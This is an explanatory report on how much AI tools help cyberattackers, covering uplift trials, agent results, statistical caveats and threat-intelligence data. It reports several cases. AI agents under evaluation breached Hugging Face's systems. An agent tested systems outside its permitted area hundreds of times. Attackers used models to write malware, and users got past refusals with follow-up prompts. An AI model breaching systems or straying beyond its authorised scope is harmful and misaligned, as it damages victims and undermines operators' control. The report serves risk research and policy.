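# AI uplift to cyberattacks: what has been observed, and whether it can forecast a sudden jump in risk

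## What AI uplift means and what would count as a sudden jump

AI uplift to cyberattacks is the difference that AI tools make to an attacker's success, speed, cost or reach, compared with the same attacker working without them. AI plainly helps some attackers. It is much less clear whether it has changed the number of attacks, their nature or the damage they do, and less clear still whether the help seen so far can be used to predict a sudden change.

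Governments would like to use the uplift observed so far to forecast a sudden jump in risk. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up, described an "evidence dilemma" in its *Preliminary Report*: policymakers need evidence to make decisions, but by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to make them. Forecasting from early signs would let policymakers act sooner, provided that those signs do predict a jump.

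### How an attack proceeds

Security specialists describe a cyberattack as a chain of steps. A well-known version from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin has seven: attackers choose and study a target, prepare their tools, deliver them (often with a deceptive e-mail), break in, secure lasting access, direct operations remotely, and carry out their aim, which may be theft, destruction or extortion. In a ransomware attack, for instance, criminals lock the victim's files and demand payment. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses this chain to work out where AI might help attackers.

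Many break-ins depend on a vulnerability, a flaw in software that could let someone do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is a working way to use the flaw. Publicly known flaws usually receive a numbered entry, called a CVE, in a public list. The software's maker can repair the flaw with an update, or patch, which protects only the people who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch when someone finds or uses it.

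An attacker can ask an AI model for advice, or hand part of the work to an AI agent, a model that runs tools and takes many steps by itself towards a goal. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. Developers lose this control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Attackers can use such models entirely offline (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*), so nobody has a record of what they asked.

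How much the help is worth depends on which step of an attack it applies to. Rodriguez and colleagues looked for bottlenecks, the steps that limit the whole attack. Suppose an intrusion takes ten days, of which the attacker spends one writing code and six looking for a way in. A tool that does the coding instantly saves one day, while one that halves the search saves three. They argued that the main danger from AI is that it could make steps that used to demand scarce expertise far faster and easier, such as finding a zero-day, which can take specialists months.

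### Uplift as a comparison

Saying that AI helped an attacker means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without AI. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, because the same person cannot make the same attempt both with and without the tool, but researchers can estimate it. The standard method is a controlled trial that compares a group that has access to the model with a group that does not, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). RAND, an American research organisation, has run such a trial on hacking.

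Suppose 10% of attempts succeed without AI and 15% succeed with it. The uplift is 5 percentage points as a difference, or 1.5 times as a ratio. Either measure can mislead on its own. A rise from 0.1% to 0.15% is also 1.5 times, but it adds an average of half a success per 1,000 attempts, while the rise from 10% to 15% adds 50. A rise from 90% to 95% also adds 50, but its ratio is less than 1.06.

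The answer also depends on what tools the comparison group has. Uplift is much harder to show over people with a search engine, ordinary hacking tools and last year's chatbot than over people with nothing. This issue was central to an earlier dispute over open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) examined "marginal risk", the risk that such models add to what was already possible, and found that many earlier studies were not enough on their own to show that it had increased.

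Outside a trial, comparing people who use AI with people who don't can easily mislead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that when AI use and better performance occur together in an organisation, AI may not have caused the improvement, since the people who adopt it may differ from the rest. Similarly, if the most skilled criminal gangs adopt AI tools first, they will do better than gangs without them even if the tools are useless.

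The same paper shows that AI organisations use the word "uplift" loosely. A RAND paper applied it to any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute used it for the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI, which rarely used the word, meant the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human attacker. Uplift figures from different organisations therefore can't be compared without first checking what each organisation compared.

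When AI helps many attackers, the effect may appear in the scale of attacks, meaning their number, their speed and how many targets they reach. It may also appear in their character, meaning their type, who can mount them and how much of the work humans do. Rodriguez and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous, and "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated ones. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI had so far mainly accelerated or scaled up existing methods and had not created new kinds of attack.

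### Capability, use, attacks and harm

Arguments about AI and hacking often conflate four things: what a model can do in tests (capability), whether attackers use it (use), whether attacks change in scale or character (attacks), and whether victims suffer more (harm). Each can change without affecting the next.

Capability can rise without attackers using it. For example, Google used its AI agent Big Sleep to find a critical vulnerability in a widely used database engine. Test scores can also overstate what an attacker would gain. Bengio and colleagues note that results from tests where a model can read a program's source code do not reliably carry over to cases where the attacker cannot see the code.

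Attackers can use AI more without their attacks changing. Security researchers have found malicious programs that call on an AI service while they run, but Bengio and colleagues describe these programs as experimental and easy to disrupt, because the service's provider can suspend the account. More ordinary uses are probably more common. For example, a gang might draft its scam letters with a chatbot but send the same number of letters to the same people, with no difference that a victim would notice.

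Attacks can increase without causing more harm, as when criminals send ten times as many fraudulent emails and filters catch all the extra ones. Harm can also increase without any contribution from AI, if a single attack hits a company that thousands of others depend on.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits the risk from each type of attack into four factors: the number of actors, how often they attack, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm when it does. It first estimates a baseline with little or no AI, then adds uplift. The simplest calculation multiplies the factors. For example, if 100 criminals each make ten attempts a year, with a 10% chance of success and a loss of $50,000 per success, the yearly loss is $5 million. If AI raises the success rate to 15%, the loss becomes $7.5 million. If it also draws in another 100 equally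 skilled criminals, the loss becomes $15 million. But if better backups meanwhile cut the loss per success by two-thirds, the total falls back to $5 million, and AI's effect is not visible in total losses. A trial of the kind described above usually measures only the chance of success.

### The gap in the evidence

In the official assessment, Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI, but left open whether it has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. Evidence about attackers' use of AI comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, which is what security companies and AI developers publish about the attackers they track. Bengio and colleagues wrote that these sources "rarely allow for confident attribution". A rise in recorded attacks may come from AI, from something unrelated, or from defenders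 getting better at noticing attacks.

They did judge some trends between 2024 and 2025. AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the growth of phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and of deepfakes. Its contribution to the theft of data and passwords seems limited and probably secondary to other causes, even though one source they cite reported an 87% increase in ransomware and other destructive attacks. They add that some of the attackers probably would not have acted without AI. If that is right, AI may have changed who attacks while barely changing the total number of attacks.

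Bengio and colleagues support the phishing judgement by noting that the task is clearly within AI's abilities and that several sources report attackers using AI for it. This evidence of capability and use makes it very plausible that AI has contributed to the trend, but it doesn't show by how much, because nobody has compared phishing in 2025 with what it would have been without AI.

In February 2026 they knew of no real-world attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish. But that summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

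### What counts as a jump

Almost any steep trend looks sudden to someone who hasn't been following it, so "sudden jump" also needs a definition. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), a study of past technologies, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a quantity stands at 600 units and has been growing by two units a year, and five years later an invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

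For AI, months are a more useful unit. Suppose the best score on a hacking test is 40 and has been rising by two points a month. Three months later, the trend would put the score at 46, but a new model scores 60. At the earlier rate, that 20-point gain would have taken ten months instead of three, so the model is seven months ahead of the trend. In general, a model's lead in months is its gain divided by the earlier monthly rate, minus the months that passed. Testers have looked for such a jump in the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

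Fast growth alone is not a sudden jump. If attacks double every six months, they increase 64-fold in three years without departing from the trend. A single jump equal to seven months of progress, followed by slow growth, might well be less harmful to victims. Catching up to the trend after a delay is not a jump either. Under AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a hundred years without progress, followed by all the expected progress at once, counts as a discontinuity of zero.

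How far a jump appears to be ahead of the trend can depend heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier points. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a steeper curve that also fits the record. AI Impacts therefore reserved the word "robust" for clear departures from a well-established trend. It also waited for a second jump in a row before treating a faster rate as the new trend. Both precautions matter for AI and hacking, where many data series cover only a few years and the tests keep changing.

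A jump in one measure may also not appear in another. Nuclear weapons were roughly 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per unit of weight, yet AI Impacts found no clear sign that they made explosives more cost-effective, though the evidence was weak. Penicillin did not suddenly put the reduction in American syphilis deaths more than ten years ahead of trend. Across the trends AI Impacts studied, jumps appeared in 13 of 16 for product features, such as ship size, but in only 2 of 6 for how well a product did its job. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these proportions don't show how common jumps are in general. They do suggest caution about treating a jump in a technical measure as a jump in what people care about.

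In hacking, a jump in capability would be a model that scores many months ahead of the trend. A jump in use would be attackers adopting AI far faster than before. This could happen without any advance in the most capable models, if an open-weight model caught up with what only closely guarded models could do. A jump in harm would be losses, outages or injuries rising well above their earlier trend.

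### What a warning of crisis has to specify

In June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, jointly warned that they expected the most advanced AI models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. They wrote in the US National Security Agency's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

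This is a claim about capability with only a loose date. It doesn't specify what event would confirm it or how large the change must be, and "months" sets no deadline, so the claim can hardly turn out false and nobody can score it as a forecast. The signatories may not mind, since they wanted company boards to install patches faster and replace outdated systems, which would be worth doing at any pace of change.

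A testable claim of imminent crisis specifies an event, a size and a date, such as "Before the end of 2027, ransomware will interrupt care at 200 or more American hospitals within a single quarter, according to a named agency's count." Calling that a sudden jump also requires knowing the earlier trend. Suppose the count had been 40 hospitals a quarter and rising by five each quarter. If it reached 200 a year later, it would be seven years ahead of trend, because 32 quarters' worth of growth would have happened in four. Establishing that AI was the cause would also require an estimate of how many of those hospitals criminals would have hit without it.

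## A trial of attackers with and without AI, and its repeat with AI agents

RAND ran its hacking trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), with recruits standing in for criminals. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, report that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned half to a group that could use AI tools and half to a control group that could not, so only chance could make one group more skilled or persistent than the other.

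### Chatbots in 2025

Participants had eight hours to attempt three attack chains of differing difficulty. Each chain was a series of questions that followed an attack from beginning to end. The chains were capture-the-flag tasks, which are hacking exercises that a player solves by retrieving a hidden string from a test system. They covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and using vulnerabilities. RAND compared novices with more technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

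The AI tools included leading 2025 models from OpenAI (o3 and GPT-5), Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7) and Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Participants used them as chatbots, describing the problem, reading the answer and then acting on it themselves.

On the easiest chain, the share of novices who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without. For technical participants, the gap was 5 points. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Aguirre and colleagues found that the differences in completion were generally not statistically significant, so gaps of this size would appear fairly often by chance even if AI made no difference.

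Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, in which AI gave beginners some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Such help does little for the final result if the difficulty lies later. For example, if novices complete each of five steps half the time, about 3% finish the chain. If AI raises the success rate on the first step to 90% and doesn't change the others, still less than 6% finish. Early help may matter anyway, because a beginner who doesn't give up in the first hour is a more persistent attacker, which RAND advised companies to prepare for.

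Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. RAND therefore measured how much models helped with their safeguards in place. An attacker using an open-weight model without safeguards would avoid those delays, although the model might be weaker.

Safeguards can change while a trial is running. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run human-uplift studies. One, who was working on a cybersecurity study, had noticed many more refusals from nominally the same model, because its developer had updated it. If that happens partway through a trial, early and late participants have in effect used different tools.

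### Why "insignificant" does not mean "none"

How much a trial can detect depends on how many people are in each comparison. If RAND's participants had split evenly between novices and technical people, there would have been about 40 novices with AI and 40 without. Suppose that about 30% of them finished the easiest chain. The standard error of the difference between the two groups, a measure of how much it would vary by luck from one trial to the next, is then

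√(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/40 + 1/40)) ≈ 0.10, or about 10 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval, roughly two standard errors either side of the 18-point difference, runs from about −2 to +38 points. It includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. But it also includes a rise in novices' success rate from 11% to 49%, which is more than a fourfold increase. A trial of this size can't rule out either possibility, and 18 points remains its best single estimate.

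A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. With 40 people per group and a true effect of 18 points, the power is about 43%. Reaching the customary 80% would take nearly 100 people per group. For a true effect of 5 points, the gap RAND saw among technical participants, it would take about 1,300 per group. Few uplift studies are close to that size. Across the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median sample was 110 people in total.

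The suggestion that AI helps novices more than it helps technical people is even less certain. It rests on the 13-point gap between two estimated differences, 18 and 5 points, and that gap is more uncertain than either estimate. On the same illustrative numbers, its interval runs from about −15 to +41 points. Aguirre and colleagues say only that the larger estimate for novices "may be indicative" of the skill-levelling seen in other studies.

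A large hacking contest produced a similar pattern. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 120 teams with AI agents and 958 teams without them attempted 36 challenges over 72 hours. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams across all participants, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%, and the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the contest is only weak evidence that AI helps less skilled hackers more than skilled ones.

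RAND reports that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither result was statistically significant. The comparison also covers only people who finished, and AI may change who finishes. For example, eight novices might finish in four hours each without AI. With AI, the same eight might need only two hours each, while seven weaker novices also finish, in six hours each. The average time with AI would then be 3.9 hours, almost the same as without it, even though AI halved the time of everyone who would have finished anyway. The true speedup for novices could therefore be larger than 2.2 times, but because so few people finished, it could also be much smaller.

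### The floor under the harder chains

The harder chains had a different problem, which statisticians call a floor effect. When a test is so difficult that nearly everyone scores zero, it can't measure improvements that stop short of success. For example, a novice who gets 10% of the way alone and 70% of the way with a chatbot scores zero both times.

Adding participants would only slowly make it easier to detect an effect on hard attacks. If AI doubled the chance of finishing a hard chain of attack steps from 1% to 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With about 79 people in each group, roughly one person would finish without AI and one or two with it.

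Despite the floor effect, the result still sets an upper limit on what the chatbots achieved. If none of 79 AI users had finished a given chain, the true completion rate for people like them would very probably be below 4%. Aguirre and colleagues could therefore say with some confidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not make the harder attacks routinely achievable in eight hours. They had much less evidence about whether people had come closer to completing them.

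A biology trial from the same period had the same difficulty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested 153 novices on a series of laboratory tasks (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots). Of those with AI, 5.2% finished the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Yet when the researchers modelled progress through the intermediate steps, they put the probability that AI had helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

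Finer measures can reveal much more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions at a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The tasks were also of a different kind, with no laboratory work, so the larger effect can't be attributed to better measurement alone.

The laboratory trial also shows that the reason for a null result can disappear quickly. In one task, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials appeared to have requested the right ones, but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that they lacked practical skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. Bad advice from the AI caused part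 of the failure, and the 2026 models they examined no longer made several of the same mistakes.

### The same challenges with an AI agent

RAND soon had a comparable result for hacking. In June 2026, less than a month after the trial came out, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, running the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20.

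The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge. They supervised it only lightly, to work around frozen processes. In one case, a model also built on another model's progress on the target, which saved some time and money.

The repeat had no control group, but the unaided participants in the original trial can serve as a rough substitute. Almost none of them finished the harder chains in eight hours, and there is little reason to think similar people without AI would have done much better a few months later. If novices could get the same results from the agent as RAND did, their uplift on those chains would be close to 100 percentage points, which is large enough to see without more refined statistics.

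The repeat's main weakness is that it did not test novices using the agent. Sperisen and colleagues measured what an agent did for researchers who knew the challenges. A beginner would have to install the software, start it, notice when it was stuck and keep trying if it refused. None of this takes hacking skill, and the researchers point out that chatbots can help with the installation. Still, the trial had shown how badly people can do with a capable tool, and one interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study expected complete beginners to gain little from AI until they had spent some months learning to use it.

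RAND's conclusion is still plausible. Unskilled attackers have long relied on malicious programs written by others, and an agent can now write and run such programs on demand. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". A low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services in a widespread attack in February 2026, according to *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

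The two studies differ in how much the user's skill matters. With a chatbot, the result depends heavily on the user's ability to judge its advice and act on it. When an agent does the whole job, the user's ability hardly matters, so novices and experts get similar results and the least skilled gain the most. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, it adds 93 percentage points for someone who would have succeeded 2% of the time without it, and 5 points for someone who would have succeeded 90% of the time. The gain for novices matters more for estimates of risk, because far more people lack hacking skills than have them.

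### People working with agents

A later experiment did give agents to people, although not to beginners. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. They paired the participants, mainly by experience, and randomly chose which member of each pair could use AI. Everyone had eight hours to explore an identical test network. The AI users had Claude Code running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers chose this model partly because it rarely refused authorised security work.

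Experts checked each reported weakness and gave it one to eight points for severity. On average, participants with AI found 15.3 valid weaknesses and scored 66 points, compared with 5.6 weaknesses and 27 points for those without it. The AI user scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which would be very unlikely by chance.

The study was much smaller than RAND's but produced a far clearer answer because its points scale registered partial success, matching removed some of the variation between people, and the effect was large. The outcome closest to a completed attack was getting past the outer part of the network and finding a weakness in the internal systems. Of the AI users, 13 of 20 did this, compared with 3 of 20 in the other group. A rough 95% interval for that difference of 50 percentage points runs from 24 to 76.

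Skill still mattered. The highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI, while the best AI user scored 135. Yu and colleagues also let the same agent work alone. It scored 76, more than the average participant in either group, but it never reached the internal systems. It kept working on one outer system, where it found many weaknesses that led no further. Participants who used the agent tended to redirect it. One pressed on after the model reported that it had run out of options, and later got in. Another accepted a similar report and stopped. The agent worked alone only once, so its failure may partly have been bad luck, but the result is consistent with the agent still benefiting from supervision on a large, open-ended target.

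The AI's help came with less control over which systems were tested. Fifteen of the 20 AI users tested systems outside the permitted area, compared with two of the participants without AI. The AI users did so 505 times in total, and the others 8 times. Four people accounted for most of these cases. Criminals have no permitted area to respect, but they might still want to keep an agent from straying, because each extra system it touches is another chance of being detected.

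The participants all had some experience of such work, so the experiment provides little evidence about novices. It also used only one network and one model. The unaided group had no AI at all, which makes the uplift easy to interpret but is becoming unrealistic. In a survey by the same researchers, 159 of 167 people with experience of penetration testing had used AI for it in the past year.

### A jump in capability or a change of tool

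RAND's second study used newer models than the first and tested an agent instead of a person using a chatbot. Separating the effects of these two changes would take at least two more tests, one with a 2025 model running as an agent and one with a 2026 model answering questions as a chatbot. RAND's results include neither test, but other studies give some idea of what they might have shown.

The choice of AI tool affects the results. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 contestants who could use an AI assistant in a 24-hour university hacking contest. The contestants often held the models back by giving vague instructions and leaving out necessary details. Agents working alone on the same 17 new challenges avoided this problem, and the best earned enough points for second place overall, at a cost of about $96. In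 *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), an agent system built by the researchers beat nine of ten professionals on a live university network, while existing systems such as OpenAI's Codex did worse than most of the professionals.

Agents were therefore available while RAND's trial was still running. Some of the apparent progress between the two studies arose because RAND gave its participants chatbots when a well-informed attacker could already have used agents. Developers and governments could easily have read the trial as evidence about AI in 2025 generally, though it tested only chatbots.

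But the tool is only part of the explanation. Tang and colleagues tried four agent designs with three models each, and all the designs did similarly badly with the weaker models. A good design seems to let a model use the ability it has, but not exceed it. Models were also improving quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, that length would have roughly tripled between August 2025 and April 2026, the dates RAND gives for the chatbots and the agents.

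Steady progress of that kind could take models from almost always failing to always succeeding without any jump in skill. If a chain would take an expert two hours, and the models' limit rises from one hour to three, they go from usually failing to usually succeeding. In the five-step chain described earlier, raising the chance of completing each step from 50% to 80% raises the share of attempts that reach the end from 3% to 33%, and at 95% per step it is 77%. A test that records only completed attacks will make gradual improvement look abrupt.

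Both changes therefore most likely contributed. RAND's pair of studies can't show whether capability departed from its trend, because two measurements taken with different tools don't establish a trend. The studies do support the narrower but still important claim that, within a few months of the trial's end, an ordinary commercial agent could quickly and cheaply complete tasks that had defeated nearly everyone in the trial. At least on these challenges, the skill a person needed fell abruptly.

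Such rapid change makes it hard to base policy on trials. RAND's trial was a sound test of the tools it covered, but the agent results describe AI as of April 2026, and the trial was published at the end of May. Repeating a trial is slow because each new model requires new participants. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought that studies often confuse how well people can use AI for a task now with how well they could use the same model after several more years of practice. The decision whether to release a model depends on the latter, which a trial with today's users does not measure.

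Neither RAND study included defenders who could notice an attack and respond. Their absence matters more as agents get faster. An agent that needs 50 minutes to work through a chain will fail if someone cuts off its access after 20, but will succeed if nobody looks until the next morning. Sperisen and colleagues add that AI may also be helping defenders, which a test of attack alone doesn't measure. They want future tests to include active defenders, although such tests are costly to build and their results depend on how good the defenders are. Making a passive target harder may not be enough for long. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardened simulated company network, which contained no planted route for them to find.

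## Who uses AI to attack: banned accounts and criminal forums

RAND's participants were recruits doing exercises. Records of how real attackers use AI come mainly from AI companies, which can see what people type into their models, and from open criminal forums, where anyone who joins can read members' posts. The companies describe attackers who use AI for more and more of their work, while forum researchers have found a lot of talk about AI but few people whose hacking it has changed.

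### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found the accounts. The study leaves out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to show what their users had been doing.

The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' broad aims, called tactics, and the techniques used to achieve them. Their 13,873 observations covered 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

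Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools or other capabilities, and nearly all of those (560 accounts, or 67% of the total) used it to write malware. About 84% used it to avoid detection. Far fewer used it inside a victim's network. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for "lateral movement", or spreading from one compromised computer to others.

Over the year, AI use moved somewhat towards the later stages of an attack. Between the first six months and the second, phishing fell by 8.6% and the development of capabilities by 12%, while searching for user accounts inside compromised systems rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) presents this as a sign that attackers are applying AI deeper in their operations. But Guru and colleagues write that the most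 common techniques and their frequency didn't change much, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year.

### How the risk score works

The study's best-known result concerns risk, which Guru and colleagues scored from 0 to 100 by adding three parts:

- **Threat** (up to 35 points) covers how clearly the person meant harm, their technical skill, their attempts to evade detection and any links to known attackers. Claude itself graded their skill, based on their prompts and use of tools.
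- **Vulnerability** (up to 35 points) covers how much the model could contribute to the harm and which product the person used. AI agents for programming and direct access for software score highest, because they make it easier to automate an attack.
- **Impact** (up to 30 points) combines the scores of automated classifiers with investigators' judgement of the actual or potential consequences.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, so that a worrying case would still stand out when one was missing. Suppose someone with obvious criminal intent uses a capable agent to build working malware but has no known victims. With 28 points for threat, 28 for vulnerability and none for impact, this person would score 56, well above the study's average of 46.8. Adding makes sense for deciding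 whom to investigate first, but it also means that scores can rise without any increase in harm. Guru and colleagues say the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The score doesn't measure uplift either, because no part of it estimates what the same person could have done without Claude. The score also rises with the person's skill, even though an expert who could have written the malware alone gains less from the model than a beginner who couldn't.

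Having a model grade its own misusers is probably only a minor weakness here. When Guru and colleagues removed the skill grade, the six highest-scoring accounts stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 barely changed. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.96, where 1 would mean they were identical. This check doesn't cover the automated classifiers that contribute to the impact score.

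### The rise from 33% to 56%

About 33% of the accounts scored as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year, and 56% did in the second half. Most of the change was from low to medium. Guru and colleagues report that a majority of accounts in the second half were medium risk, so at most about 6% were high or critical.

Chance is very unlikely to explain the rise of nearly 23 percentage points, since the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points if the accounts were split evenly between the two halves. Unlike RAND's trial, the study has plenty of cases, but they are not a random sample.

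The jump may also overstate how much the scores changed. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, raising the average by about six points would be enough to move the share above a fixed cut-off from 33% to 56%, because many accounts would lie near the cut-off. This may explain why the share of riskier accounts rose so much while the techniques changed so little.

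Better detection could produce the same rise with no change in attackers at all. Imagine that 1,000 people misuse a model in each half of the year, and that 200 of them are higher-risk both times. In the first half, the company catches and documents 20% of the higher-risk people and 10% of the rest:

- 40 higher-risk accounts and 80 low-risk accounts, so 33% are higher-risk.

The company then improves its detection of serious misuse and catches 50% of the higher-risk people, but still only 10% of the rest:

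- 100 higher-risk accounts and 80 low-risk accounts, so 56% are higher-risk.

The true share was 20% throughout.

Changes in detection could explain the whole rise only if they made the chance of catching a higher-risk person, relative to the chance of catching a low-risk one, about 2.5 times as large. A smaller increase would be enough if attackers had also changed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but they also saw more people asking for help with live operations, including people with low or medium skill. Attackers probably did change somewhat, but we can't tell how much from the published figures. Applying the same detection system to both halves of the year would give a fairer comparison.

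The requirement for "enough detail" could also have affected the trend, because an agent that carries out commands leaves a longer record than a short chatbot conversation does. About 80% of the accounts in the study had misused Claude Code. If agents became more popular during the year, a larger number of hands-on attackers would have left enough evidence to be included.

### The missing denominator

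Anthropic's percentages are shares of the 832 accounts it documented, not of all attackers, all attackers who use AI, or even all the accounts Anthropic banned. The study can't show that two-thirds of attackers use AI to write malware, because it could not include attackers who never used Claude.

The missing total also makes it hard to tell whether AI-assisted attacks are becoming more common. Guru and colleagues write that more people are using AI for cyber operations, but their evidence is the rising share of riskier accounts, which can rise even when the number of such accounts falls. If a company finds 300 accounts in one period, 100 of them higher-risk, and 160 in the next, 90 of them higher-risk, the share rises from 33% to 56% even though there are fewer accounts of both kinds. And even if the number of malicious accounts doubled, the reason might only be that Claude had twice as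 many users.

The number of accounts may also not match the number of people, since someone who returns after a ban may appear twice and several people may share a login. Criminals also switch between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video models. One company would see only part of such an operation. If attackers moved their phishing from Claude to a rival or to an open-weight model, Anthropic would record less phishing even if the total amount stayed the same.

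Anthropic reports that the least skilled people in the study used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, and concludes that AI now performs technical work for less capable attackers. That may be right, but similar selection could also explain why the gap is so small. Beginners who tried one or two things and gave up would often have left too little detail to be included, and leaving them out makes the remaining beginners look more like experts.

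### What Google and OpenAI reported

Google can see more of attackers' AI use than a company that sees only its own model, because its threat intelligence group also draws on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The group can therefore sometimes find traces of other companies' AI. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) described attackers using AI to become more productive in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. In May, Google described a shift from early experiments towards use on an "industrial" scale.

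By September the group's findings emphasised automation. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (SecurityWeek, 2026) describes a criminal gang that used an AI coding tool to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. State-linked groups from China, Iran and North Korea also used AI, for tasks such as researching targets and translating deceptive messages. *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that so many groups had adopted AI that the researchers advised defenders to expect it to play some part in future attacks.

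In November Google reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to systems of several autonomous AI agents. The post, headlined *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, also promoted Google's AI security product. The claim may be true, but Google's commercial interest is a reason to want numbers that support it.

Google's descriptions are also difficult to turn into a trend. In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced "a new operational phase", in which attackers deployed new kinds of malware that relied on AI, as well as using AI to be more productive. Six months later, Google described the activity as industrial in scale, and six months after that it said agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold". These phrases suggest steady escalation, but they don't measure how many attackers reached each stage, so nobody can use them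 to distinguish a sudden jump from ordinary growth.

According to National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, Google found that underground prices for stolen AI accounts and access credentials had more than doubled in 2026. This suggests that criminals value AI more than they did, though prices also rise when supply shrinks, for instance because AI companies close stolen accounts faster. Many buyers may also want cheap access for purposes other than hacking.

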